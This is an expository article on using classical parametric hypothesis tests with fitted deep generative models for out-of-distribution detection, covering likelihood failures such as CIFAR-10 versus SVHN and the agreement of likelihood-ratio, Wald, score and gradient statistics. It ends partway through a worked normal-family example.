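# Classical parametric hypothesis tests for out-of-distribution detection with a fitted generative model

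## Background: fitted densities and hypothesis tests

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether new data come from the same distribution as an earlier dataset. It matters wherever a trained model returns an answer for any input. For example, a classifier of chest X-rays will output a diagnosis even for a photograph of a cat.

One statistical way to detect out-of-distribution data is to fit a probability model to *clean data*, which has been curated to contain no outliers. An analyst can then test the hypothesis that a new point, or a small *test batch* of $n$ points, came from that model. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) set up the problem this way for deep neural networks in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, with parametric tests, the oldest of which dates from 1928.

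### Models that supply a likelihood

A parametric family $p_\theta$ is a set of probability densities indexed by parameters $\theta$, such as the mean and variance of a normal distribution or the weights of a deep generative model, which often number in the millions. Fitting means choosing one member of the family, usually by maximum likelihood, where $\theta_0$ is the value of $\theta$ that maximizes $\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i)$ over the clean data. The density $p_{\theta_0}$ is the *fitted model*, and $\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the log-likelihood of a point $x$.

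A density gives a probability only when integrated over a region, and its value at a point depends on the coordinates. If a variable is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is the same throughout that interval, but the density of its square is five times as high at 0.01 as at 0.25. So a point has low density only relative to a chosen representation, such as raw pixel values.

Model types differ in how they arrive at the log-likelihood. An autoregressive model splits the data point into components and predicts each from those before it:

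$$\log p(x) = \sum_j \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}).$$

PixelCNN, a well-known example, works through an image pixel by pixel. The sum is exact.

A normalizing flow uses an invertible function $f$ that carries a data point to a latent vector $z = f(x)$ of the same size, where the density is simple, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then gives

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

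The second term corrects for how much $f$ locally stretches or squeezes volume. In one dimension, $f(x) = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ gives the normal density, with a correction of $-\log \sigma$. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the matrix of derivatives has 3,072 rows and columns, and a general determinant of that size takes a lot of computation. Flows such as Glow therefore use layers that copy part of the input and scale and shift the rest by amounts computed from the copied part. The matrix for such a layer is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries.

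Continuous normalizing flows replace the stack of layers with a differential equation, $dx/dt = v_\theta(x,t)$, which moves points from noise at $t=0$ to data at $t=1$. To find the likelihood of an image, a solver runs the equation backwards to the noise and keeps account of the expansion along the path:

$$\log p_1(x(1)) = \log p_0(x(0)) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x}\right) dt.$$

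According to Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the trace is estimated with random probe vectors, usually fewer than ten. Most current models of this type learn $v_\theta$ by *flow matching*. Training draws a noise vector $x_0$, a data point $x_1$ and a random time $t$, forms the mixture $(1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and regresses the network's output there onto the straight-line velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The differential equation only has to be solved to draw a sample or compute a likelihood. People call this likelihood exact, meaning exact up to the solver's tolerance and the noise in the trace estimate.

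A variational autoencoder (VAE) supplies less. It posits a hidden variable $z$ and a network for $p(x \mid z)$, so that $p(x)$ is an integral over all $z$, which nobody can compute directly. A second network $q(z \mid x)$ proposes likely values of $z$, and training maximises the right-hand side of

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The gap between the two sides varies from point to point, so ranking points by the bound need not reproduce the ranking by true log-likelihood. Generative adversarial networks, as Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, note, give no tractable likelihood at all, and likelihood-based tests cannot use them.

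### A test on a single reading

Suppose a calibrated instrument gives readings that follow $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The *null hypothesis* for a new reading $x$ is that it came from $N(0,1)$. The *alternative* is that the instrument has drifted and $x$ came from $N(\mu,1)$ for some $\mu \neq 0$.

A test needs a *statistic*, a number computed from the data that tends to be larger when the alternative holds. Here we can use $|x|$. It also needs a *rejection region*, the set of values of the statistic for which we reject the null. With the region $|x| > 1.96$, a working instrument triggers a false alarm 5% of the time. This permitted false alarm rate is the *level* of the test.

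*Power* is the probability that a test rejects when a particular alternative is true, and it varies greatly between alternatives. If the instrument has drifted to $\mu = 3$, the test detects the drift with probability 0.85. At $\mu = 1$ the probability is only 0.17, so the test misses the drift about five times out of six. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that the instrument has not drifted.

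The *p-value* is the probability, under the null, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. A reading of 1.2 has a p-value of 0.23, and a reading of 2.5 has a p-value of 0.012. Rejecting when the p-value is at most 0.05 gives the same test as before. If the null is true and the statistic is continuous, the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is at most $\alpha$ with probability exactly $\alpha$. A p-value is *valid* if, under the null, this probability is at most $\alpha$ for every $\alpha$. The probability that the instrument is in good order differs from the p-value because it also depends on how often instruments fail.

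A different kind of fault could make the instrument stick, so that its readings cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1/6. A reading would then have to fall almost twelve standard deviations from zero to land beyond ±1.96. The test therefore has practically no power against this fault, even though its false alarm rate is still 5%.

### AUROC

Research on OOD detection mostly reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rather than level or power. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random OOD point gets a higher statistic than a random clean point, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance performance.

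For the stuck instrument, the AUROC of $|x|$ is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{6} \approx 0.105$, so in nearly nine out of ten pairs of one faulty and one good reading, the faulty reading looks less suspicious.

AUROC depends only on the ordering of the scores, as Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) point out in a proof in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It therefore doesn't measure whether a given threshold achieves its stated false-alarm rate. Suppose the analyst assumes that good readings have a standard deviation of 1, but it is really 1.2. The threshold 1.96 then produces false alarms about 10% of the time, twice the stated level. Yet if the faulty readings centre on 10, the AUROC is almost 1. Conversely, suppose a detector ignores the data and raises the alarm when a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.95. Its false-alarm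 rate is exactly 5%, but its AUROC is 0.5.

Computing an AUROC also requires a sample of OOD points. Benchmarks include one, but someone deploying a detector usually has only clean data for setting a threshold.

### Bishop's rule

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, studied neural networks used in industry, whose outputs may be unreliable for inputs that differ significantly from the training data. He fitted a density to the training inputs and flagged any new input whose log-likelihood fell below a threshold, with the monitoring of oil flow in multi-phase pipelines as his test case. The instrument test above is an instance of this rule. Under $N(0,1)$ the log-likelihood is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - x^2/2$, so $|x| > 1.96$ and "log-likelihood below −2.84" flag the same readings.

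By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if both distributions are known, thresholding the ratio $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{clean}}(x)$ gives the highest power at every significance level. If the OOD data are uniform over the region in question, the numerator is constant, so the ratio is largest where the clean density is smallest, and thresholding the clean density is optimal. Järve and colleagues build on Bishop's version of this argument and extend it to AUROC. The argument's weakness is the uniformity assumption, because images uniform over pixel values look like television static, and OOD images in practice rarely do.

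Other work of the 1990s used the same one-sided threshold. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, surveyed this literature and knew of no method in it that treated an abnormally *high* density as a warning. *FlowGuard* (2026) still uses the rule, to defend against attackers who try to copy an energy network's intrusion detector by sending it synthetic queries. A flow-matching model computes each query's likelihood, and the defence flags any query whose likelihood falls below the range set by legitimate validation queries. The paper cautions, however, that whether low or high likelihood is suspicious has to be calibrated for the particular data and model.

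### Foreign images with higher likelihood

That caution comes from a finding that Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed likelihoods for SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, while the house numbers averaged 2.389.

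Over 3,072 dimensions, a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension means that the log-density of a house number exceeded that of a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 3,300 bits on average. Histograms showed the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards high likelihood, so the gap did not come from a few odd images. The same happened with a model trained on clothing images (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), with 2.958 bits per dimension for clothing and 1.833 for digits. PixelCNN and a VAE behaved like Glow on both pairs of datasets. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

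Newer models still have this problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous flow by flow matching on each of three data sets, including CelebA (celebrity faces, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels). They scored held-out images by log-likelihood, treating low values as OOD.

| Fitted to | Tested against | AUROC of log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 |
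| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 |

An AUROC of 0.496 means that the scores order the images no better than a coin toss, whereas at 0.105 the log-likelihood separates the two sets of images rather well, but in the wrong direction. It is higher for a random house-number image than for a random CIFAR-10 photograph in roughly 89 pairs out of 100. An AUROC of 0.105 also limits the power of Bishop's rule. Because the detection rate can only rise as the permitted false-alarm rate rises, it is at most 0.105/0.95, or about 11%, at a true false-alarm rate of 5%.

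Reversing the rule to flag high likelihoods would raise the AUROC of 0.105 to 0.895, but it would also lower the 0.980 for the opposite pairing to 0.020. Without OOD examples, an analyst cannot tell which case applies, and both can occur with a single model. When Bomatter and colleagues artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the log-likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model reached an AUROC of 1.00 for added Gaussian noise, but only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast. The average over all nineteen corruptions was 0.59, though few individual corruptions scored near it. These failures have led to interest in statistics that do not rely on low likelihood alone, such as the 2019 typicality statistic, which treats a likelihood as anomalous if it is too far above or below the expected value, or the test on latent vectors that Bomatter and colleagues propose.

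Kim and Yoon found the same failure in a more extreme form with a different architecture, ResFlow, which had an AUROC of 0.026 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.997 with the roles exchanged. Cao and colleagues report the failure for speech synthesis models. Whether it occurs depends on more than the pair of data sets. ResFlow reached an AUROC of 0.880 on the pair of clothing and digit data sets that Glow failed on in 2018. The difference could be due to the model or to Kim and Yoon's preprocessing, which resized the images and repeated their single grey channel to make three.

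Detection also depends on what the model is fitted to. Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the internal features of an image classifier instead of to pixels, and computed log-likelihoods by solving a differential equation. The log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.933 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On ImageNet-200, a larger dataset with 200 classes, the same method had an average AUROC of only 0.522 against the most similar OOD sets.

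## What the null and alternative hypotheses assert

The instrument test compared $N(0,1)$ with $N(\mu,1)$, so both hypotheses were easy to state. The hypotheses for a deep generative model have three common forms, and rejecting the null means something different under each.

### Three formulations

Bergamin and colleagues use the *parametric* formulation for the classical tests. They assume that the test batch $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_n$ consists of independent draws from $p_{\tilde\theta}$, which belongs to the same family as the fitted model and has an unknown parameter value $\tilde\theta$. The null is $\tilde\theta = \theta_0$ and the alternative is $\tilde\theta \neq \theta_0$. If the family is a Glow network, the alternative covers exactly the distributions that the same network can represent with other weights.

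The *goodness-of-fit* formulation does not restrict the alternative to a parametric family. In their 2019 paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues test whether the batch came from $p_{\theta_0}$ or from some other distribution $q$, about which they assume nothing. Statisticians call such a test *omnibus*.

The *two-sample* formulation replaces the fitted model with $p_{\text{data}}$, the true distribution behind the clean data. Since $p_{\text{data}}$ is unknown, the test compares the sample being tested with a sample of clean data. The fitted model may still help measure the distance between the two samples.

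| Formulation | Null | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | the batch came from $p_{\theta_0}$ | it came from another member of the family |
| Goodness-of-fit | the batch came from $p_{\theta_0}$ | it came from any other distribution |
| Two-sample | the batch came from $p_{\text{data}}$ | it came from any other distribution |

The parametric and goodness-of-fit formulations share a null, the *model null*. For a given statistic and threshold, a test's false-alarm rate depends only on the null, so it is the same in both formulations. They differ in the set of distributions that the analyst hopes to detect. The two-sample formulation has a different null, the *data null*.

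*Practical Statistics for Particle Physicists* (2015) defines a hypothesis as *simple* if it fully specifies a distribution and *composite* if it leaves several possibilities open. All three alternatives are composite. The model null is simple once fitting has fixed $\theta_0$, and an analyst can draw samples from it. The data null also concerns a single distribution, but an unknown one, so the analyst has to estimate its properties from clean data.

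With a simple alternative, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would determine which statistic to use. But an unjustified assumption about the alternative can remove all of the test's sensitivity, according to *Learning New Physics from a Machine* (2018), a paper on searches for unknown particles in collider data. As a compromise, some searches use a small family of alternatives, such as a new particle of unknown mass, width and production rate. The method in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) uses a much richer family and chooses the alternative by fitting it to the observed data, which brings a parametric test close to an omnibus one. The method also has to limit how closely the fit follows chance fluctuations. Without any restriction, a distribution concentrated on the observed points would fit every batch, clean or not, better than the null does.

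### When the model is wrong

If the fitted model were perfect, the model null and the data null would be the same hypothesis. Suppose the fitted model is $N(0,1)$ but clean readings really come from $N(0.1, 1)$. A test at the 5% level rejects the model null when the batch mean, multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, lies beyond ±1.96. It rejects 5.1% of single clean readings, 17% of clean batches of 100, and 89% of clean batches of 1,000. Because the data null is true for clean readings, these rejections are false alarms when the test is used to check the data null, even though they correctly reject the model null.

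Liu and Briol (2024) point out in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* that almost every model is wrong, so a large enough sample will lead to rejection even when the model is good enough for its purpose. They therefore use a composite null hypothesis, which contains the model and every distribution within a chosen distance of it. These can include mixtures in which a small share of the data comes from an arbitrary contaminating source. The user has to decide how much deviation to tolerate.

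A single point can also show the difference between the two nulls. Bomatter and colleagues propose a test that runs a flow backwards to turn an image into 3,072 latent numbers. If the flow is perfect, these are independent draws from $N(0,1)$ exactly when the image comes from the clean distribution, so the test checks them for normality and for correlations. But their flow failed to turn large patches of constant background into normal noise, even in CIFAR-10 images, which they had trained it on. Such an image is clean, but its latent numbers clearly contradict the model null.

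OOD images can also satisfy the model null. Images sampled from the fitted model do so by construction, but if the model is imperfect, they are still OOD because they did not come from $p_{\text{data}}$.

Whether a hypothesis refers to the fitted model or to the data distribution matters for explaining why models of CIFAR-10 assign such high likelihoods to house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to error in the fitted model. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples, so the true density there should be zero and a threshold on it would catch every house number. They also point out that the 2019 typicality paper was about where the model's samples fall, whereas later work read it as a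 claim about the data distribution. Their argument is convincing for house numbers, but less so for two collections of similar photographs, where the same picture could plausibly appear in either.

Many tests are derived from one null but calibrated under the other. Nalisnick and colleagues state the model null, but they set the rejection threshold by computing their statistic on clean data held out from training. They also estimate the model's entropy from the training data, because this gave markedly better detection than estimating it from model samples. A threshold set on held-out clean data controls false alarms on clean data however poor the model is, so such a test rejects the data null at a known rate when that null is true. A poor model instead reduces the test's power, as Bomatter and colleagues note about their own test, which they calibrate in the same way.

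Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the model null. A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products of simple distributions, built so that many averages under the model have exact formulas. Their test computes an approximate threshold from the circuit alone and needs no held-out clean data. This helps when clean data are no longer available, but it also means that a poorly fitted circuit can cause the test to reject a large enough clean batch.

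### The premises of the parametric formulation

The parametric formulation rests on four premises, and deep generative models put most of them under strain.

**The family contains the OOD source.** Bergamin and colleagues use the family $N(\theta, I)$ in $D$ dimensions as an example, with clean data from $N(0, I)$ and $\theta_0 = 0$. The score statistic, one of the four classical statistics, here equals

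$$S = \frac{1}{n}\,\|\tilde{x}_1 + \dots + \tilde{x}_n\|^2 .$$

Under the null, $S$ has a chi-squared distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom. For $D = 100$, its mean is 100, and the test at the 5% level rejects the null when $S$ exceeds 124.

Now let the OOD source be $N(0, 1.5\,I)$, which has the same mean as the clean data but a larger variance. No value of $\theta$ produces this distribution, so it belongs to neither the null nor the alternative. $S$ is now 1.5 times a chi-squared variable and exceeds 124 with probability 0.89, so the test still detects most points from this source.

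A larger batch doesn't increase the power, however, because the sum of $n$ such points, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, still has variance 1.5 in every coordinate. The power is 0.89 whether the batch has one point or a thousand. If the source had a shifted mean $\mu$ instead, the expected value of $S$ would grow by $n\|\mu\|^2$, and a large enough batch would reveal any shift. Fitting $\theta$ to a batch gives the batch mean, so in this family the test can only compare means. It detects a larger variance because the batch mean then varies more. With a smaller variance, the batch mean varies less and $S$ tends to be lower than for clean data. For a source that always returns the origin, $S$ is always zero.

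So the test can still be useful if the first premise is false, and the false-alarm rate is unaffected because it depends only on the null. But any guarantee that power rises towards 1 as the batch grows applies only to distributions within the family.

Under the null hypothesis, the points are independent draws. Suppose a faulty data pipeline delivers one clean reading $x$ ten times. In one dimension, $S$ becomes $10x^2$, and the test rejects whenever $|x| > 0.62$, which happens 54% of the time. Neighbouring frames of a video cause a milder form of this problem. The rejection is justified in the sense that the batch is not an independent sample from $p_{\theta_0}$, but each reading on its own has the right distribution. Goodness-of-fit and two-sample tests usually assume independence too. When $n = 1$, the assumption places no constraint on the test data.

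An OOD test that treats $\theta_0$ as known ignores the error in estimating it from finite data, which makes theoretical p-values too small on average. Particle physicists include a similar uncertainty in the hypotheses themselves. In *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine* (2021), the reference distribution depends on *nuisance parameters*, such as detector calibrations, whose values are not known exactly but are constrained by auxiliary measurements. The null is then composite, meaning that it allows any plausible values of these parameters, and only a discrepancy that none of these values can explain counts as new physics.

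Stating the hypotheses as $\tilde\theta = \theta_0$ and $\tilde\theta \neq \theta_0$ assumes that different parameters give different distributions, a property called *identifiability*. It holds for $N(\theta, I)$ but fails even for a mixture of two normal distributions. For example, a mixture with 30% of its weight at 0 and 70% at 5 can be written with either component first, so two different parameter vectors give the same density. A neural network has far more such duplicates, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves its output unchanged. So $\tilde\theta \neq \theta_0$ can be true even when a batch follows the fitted model exactly. Writing the hypotheses as $p_{\tilde\theta} = p_{\theta_0}$ and $p_{\tilde\theta} \neq p_{\theta_0}$ fixes this, but it doesn't fix the statistics that use the inverse of the Fisher information, since Bergamin and colleagues warn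 that this inverse might not exist for a deep generative model.

### One point or a batch

A system that decides whether to pass an input on to a classifier has to test each input separately, whereas most goodness-of-fit tests evaluate a collection, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Testing inputs separately reduces the sample size and also makes some departures from the null hypothesis undetectable, because they do not affect the statistic for a single point.

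Bergamin and colleagues give an example of this. Clean data again come from $N(0, I)$, and OOD points are drawn the same way, but each coordinate is replaced by its absolute value. For $n = 1$ the score statistic is $\|\tilde{x}\|^2$. Changing signs does not affect the squares, so the statistic has the same distribution for OOD and clean points, and the test at the 5% level has 5% power. With two points, positive coordinates add up where random signs would often cancel. In 100 dimensions the expected statistic is then 164 for OOD data, compared with 100 for clean data, and the power is about 99%.

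Some departures can't be detected from a single point with any statistic. If a broken image server returns the same ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog for every request, any one response looks normal, but a batch of ten reveals the repetition. But rejecting a batch doesn't show which of its points are OOD, or whether any individual point is unusual.

High dimensionality partly makes up for having only one data point. Bomatter and colleagues treat the 3,072 latent coordinates of one image as a sample of size 3,072, which is large enough for a standard test of normality. This works because the latent coordinates are independent and identically distributed under the null hypothesis that the image came from the model, while the pixels are neither.

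Being OOD is a property of the source that produced a point, and the point can only provide evidence about that source. Zhang and colleagues prove that if clean and OOD sources can produce the same points, no test can separate the two sources without error, even if it uses the true clean density. They also prove that every single-point statistic is powerless against some alternatives.

This is why a point that passes the test may still be OOD. The instrument test at the 5% level detects a drift to $\mu = 1$ with probability 0.17. If half of all instruments have drifted this far, 83% of their readings pass, along with 95% of the readings from good instruments. About 47% of the readings that pass then come from drifted instruments, only slightly less than the 50% before testing.

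### The objection of Li and colleagues

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that OOD detectors do not measure what their users want to know. It mainly criticizes detection with classifiers, but extends the criticism to density models. A user wants the probability that $x$ is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds of this are proportional to the Neyman–Pearson ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the clean density. A density model supplies only the denominator, which generally does not determine the ratio. A change of coordinates can also change $p(x)$ without changing the ratio.

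A better model of the clean data can therefore be a worse detector. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, clean data come from $N(0,1)$, OOD data from $N(2,1)$, and the model is $N(\mu,1)$. With the correct model, $\mu = 0$, ranking points by low likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.855. As $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the clean data worse, but the AUROC rises towards 0.921 because the ranking puts larger values of $x$ first.

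Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier and then gradually replaced the mixture's estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The likelihood of clean test data fell, while the AUROC against a set of OOD images rose steadily.

Their most telling example has 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, and breeds are equally common within each species, each dog breed has probability 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. Dogs then look more OOD than cats because each dog breed's likelihood is 100 times lower. But a user who wants to detect other animals and inanimate objects has no reason to be more suspicious of dogs than of cats.

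The example is a smaller problem for a hypothesis test than for a ranking. Half of all clean animals are dogs, so a dog has a p-value of 0.5 under a low-likelihood test and is not rejected. The false-alarm rate is exactly the nominal one, but the test loses power. If the model mistakenly assigns a fox a probability of 1/1,000, the fox also gets a p-value of 0.5, and any threshold that catches it will flag all the dogs too.

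Li and colleagues argue that switching from density to typicality does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose which feature makes a point typical. Under $N(0, I)$ in $d$ dimensions, nearly all points have length close to $\sqrt{d}$ and an average coordinate close to 0. The origin is typical in its average but highly atypical in length. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 has length exactly $\sqrt{d}$, which is typical, but its average of 1 is highly atypical.

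A defender of these tests can reply that the hypotheses concern distributions, not kinds of object. If a batch contains only huskies, then it did not come from a population of 1,010 breeds, and rejecting the null is correct even if the user only cares about new species. The data null is false both when new classes appear (the standard term is *semantic shift*) and when the inputs change but the labels still apply, as with photographs from a different camera (*covariate shift*).

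The reply is sound, but it leaves the test with substantial limits. A user can't tell from a valid p-value whether the change matters, and for a covariate shift might prefer a classifier that copes with the new camera to an alarm. A single statistic also isn't enough to identify what kind of change has occurred. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the scores of several existing detectors, mostly classifier-based, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, butterflies, handwritten digits and other OOD data. The detectors separated each of these from clean images well, but the scores of the different OOD sets overlapped heavily, so the scores were much less accurate for identifying which set an image came from.

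The reply also leaves open which departures a test should be good at detecting. Li and colleagues suggest modelling a coarser description of the data that keeps only the distinctions relevant to the user. If the description records species instead of breeds, for example, dogs and cats each have probability 1/2, and a fox has probability 0. But choosing a representation means making an assumption about the OOD data, as the uniformity condition of Järve and colleagues already implied. Li and colleagues also admit that the right representation may be hard to specify, even for a user who knows what should count as OOD.

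## The likelihood ratio, Wald, score and gradient statistics

Under the parametric null hypothesis, the parameter $\tilde\theta$ that generated the test batch equals $\theta_0$. Although $\tilde\theta$ is unknown, the batch contains information about it, which the four classical statistics use to measure how badly $\theta_0$ describes the batch compared with other members of the family.

### Definitions

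All four are built from the log-likelihood of the batch,

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),$$

with the data held fixed and $\theta$ free to vary. If parameter values are positions on a map, $\ell(\theta)$ is the height of the ground at $\theta$. Three further quantities enter the formulas:

- $\hat\theta$ is the value of $\theta$ that maximizes $\ell$. Finding it means refitting the model to the test batch alone.
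- $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_0)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of $\ell$ at $\theta_0$, or the slope of the ground there. Since $\theta_0$ maximizes the likelihood of the clean data, the gradients of the clean points sum to zero at $\theta_0$. Those of a test batch generally don't.
- $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information. To obtain it, multiply the gradient of $\ell$ at $\theta$ by its own transpose, and average the resulting matrix over batches of $n$ points drawn from $p_\theta$. It grows in proportion to $n$ and measures how precisely such a batch determines each parameter.

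| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | $S_{LR} = 2\,(\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta_0))$ | height gained by refitting |
| Wald | $S_W = (\hat\theta-\theta_0)^T I(\hat\theta)\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$ | distance moved in parameters |
| Score | $S_S = g^T I(\theta_0)^{-1} g$ | slope at $\theta_0$ |
| Gradient | $S_G = g^T(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$ | slope times distance |

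Bergamin and colleagues trace the likelihood ratio to Neyman and Pearson in 1928, the Wald statistic to Wald in 1943, the score statistic to Rao in 1948 and the gradient statistic to Terrell in 2002.

The Fisher information puts gradients and parameter distances on a common scale. A shift of 0.1 in a parameter is strong evidence if a batch of this size usually estimates that parameter to within 0.01, but little evidence if it estimates it only to within 1. The Wald statistic accounts for this by multiplying the squared distance by the information. The score statistic instead divides the squared gradient by the information, because $I(\theta_0)$ is also the covariance of the gradient under the null, so large gradients are expected when the information is large.

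The two scalings cancel in the gradient statistic. *Gradient statistic* (2012) explains that Terrell derived it from the score and Wald statistics and that it needs no information matrix. Its drawback is that it can be negative. Suppose $\ell$ has a low peak at $-1$ and a higher one at $5$, and $\theta_0 = 0$ lies on the slope of the low peak. The slope at $\theta_0$ is then negative and $\hat\theta - \theta_0$ is positive, so their product is negative. Lemonte and Ferrari (2010), in *The local power of the gradient test*, cite a theorem of Terrell's that rules this out when the log-likelihood is concave, but a neural network's log-likelihood is not concave.

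### Agreement in large batches

The four formulas look different, but near $\theta_0$ they approximate the same number. Write $\delta = \theta - \theta_0$ for a move away from $\theta_0$ and $J = -\nabla^2\ell(\theta_0)$ for the curvature. To second order,

$$\ell(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx \ell(\theta_0) + g^T\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T J\,\delta .$$

The right-hand side is highest where its derivative, $g - J\delta$, is zero. So refitting moves the parameters by about $J^{-1}g$, and the height gained is

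$$\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta_0) \approx g^T J^{-1} g - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g^T J^{-1} g = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g^T J^{-1} g .$$

The factor 2 in $S_{LR}$ removes the one half. Under the null, the expected value of $J$ is $I(\theta_0)$, and in a large batch the two are proportionally close. Writing $I$ for both gives

$$S_{LR} \approx g^T I^{-1} g, \qquad S_W \approx (I^{-1}g)^T\, I\, (I^{-1}g) = g^T I^{-1} g, \qquad S_G \approx g^T (I^{-1} g),$$

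and $g^T I^{-1} g$ is the score statistic by definition. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, describes the likelihood ratio, Wald and score statistics as a single quadratic form expressed in three coordinates. If the log-likelihood really is quadratic, the approximation is exact, and Buse (1982), in *The Likelihood Ratio, Wald, and Lagrange Multiplier Tests*, showed that these three are then numerically identical at every sample size.

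A case that isn't quadratic shows how fast the agreement sets in. Suppose the instrument from the first section has readings with mean 0, the family is $N(0,\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma$ as its parameter, and the fitted value is 1. If the squares of the readings in a batch average $v$, then $\hat\sigma = \sqrt{v}$, and the statistics are

$$S_{LR} = n(v - 1 - \log v), \quad S_W = \frac{2n(\sqrt{v}-1)^2}{v}, \quad S_S = \frac{n(v-1)^2}{2}, \quad S_G = n(v-1)(\sqrt{v}-1).$$

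| Batch | $S_{LR}$ | $S_W$ | $S_S$ | $S_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 readings, $\hat\sigma = 1.5$ | 4.39 | 2.22 | 7.81 | 6.25 |
| 1,000 readings, $\hat\sigma = 1.05$ | 4.92 | 4.54 | 5.25 | 5.13 |

With ten readings, the largest value is more than three times the smallest. At 3.84, the 5% threshold for large batches, the Wald test would accept the null and the other three would reject it. With a thousand readings and a smaller change in $\sigma$, all four statistics are close to 5.

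The Wald and gradient statistics also depend on which parameter describes the family. If the analyst uses the variance $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$, the Wald statistic for the ten readings falls from 2.22 to 1.54 and the gradient statistic rises from 6.25 to 7.81, while the likelihood ratio and score statistics do not change. This makes the Wald and gradient statistics less suitable for neural networks, whose weights are only one of many possible parameterizations of the same densities.

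The four tests also have the same power, to first order, against alternatives that approach $\theta_0$ at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$. Lemonte and Ferrari extended the expansion to the next term, where differences of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ appear, and found that none of the four tests is best in every case. So for a large batch and a family with few parameters, an analyst can choose the statistic that is easiest to compute. Besides a smooth log-likelihood, the derivation requires that $I(\theta_0)$ be invertible and that the batch hold enough information to keep $\hat\theta$ near $\theta_0$. A single image and a network with millions of weights are far from meeting these conditions.

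### The normal family with unknown mean

For the family $N(\theta, I_D)$ from the previous section, where $I_D$ is the $D \times D$ identity matrix, the log-likelihood of a batch is exactly quadratic:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{nD}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\tilde{x}_i - \theta\|^2 .$$

Let $\theta_0 = 0$, and let $\bar{x}$ be the mean of the batch. Then $\hat\theta = \bar{x}$, the gradient at zero is $n\bar{x}$, and the Fisher information is $nI_D$ for every $\theta$. Substituting these into the definitions gives

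$$S_{LR} = \sum_i \|\tilde{x}_i\|^2 - \sum_i \|\tilde{x}_i - \bar{x}\|^2 = n\|\bar{x}\|^2,$$

$$S_W = \bar{x}^T (nI_D)\,\bar{x} = n\|\bar{x}\|^2, \qquad S_S = (n\bar{x})^T\,\tfrac{1}{n}\,(n\bar{x}) = n\|\bar{x}\|^2, \qquad S_G = (n\bar{x})^T\bar{x} = n\|\bar{x}\|^2 .$$

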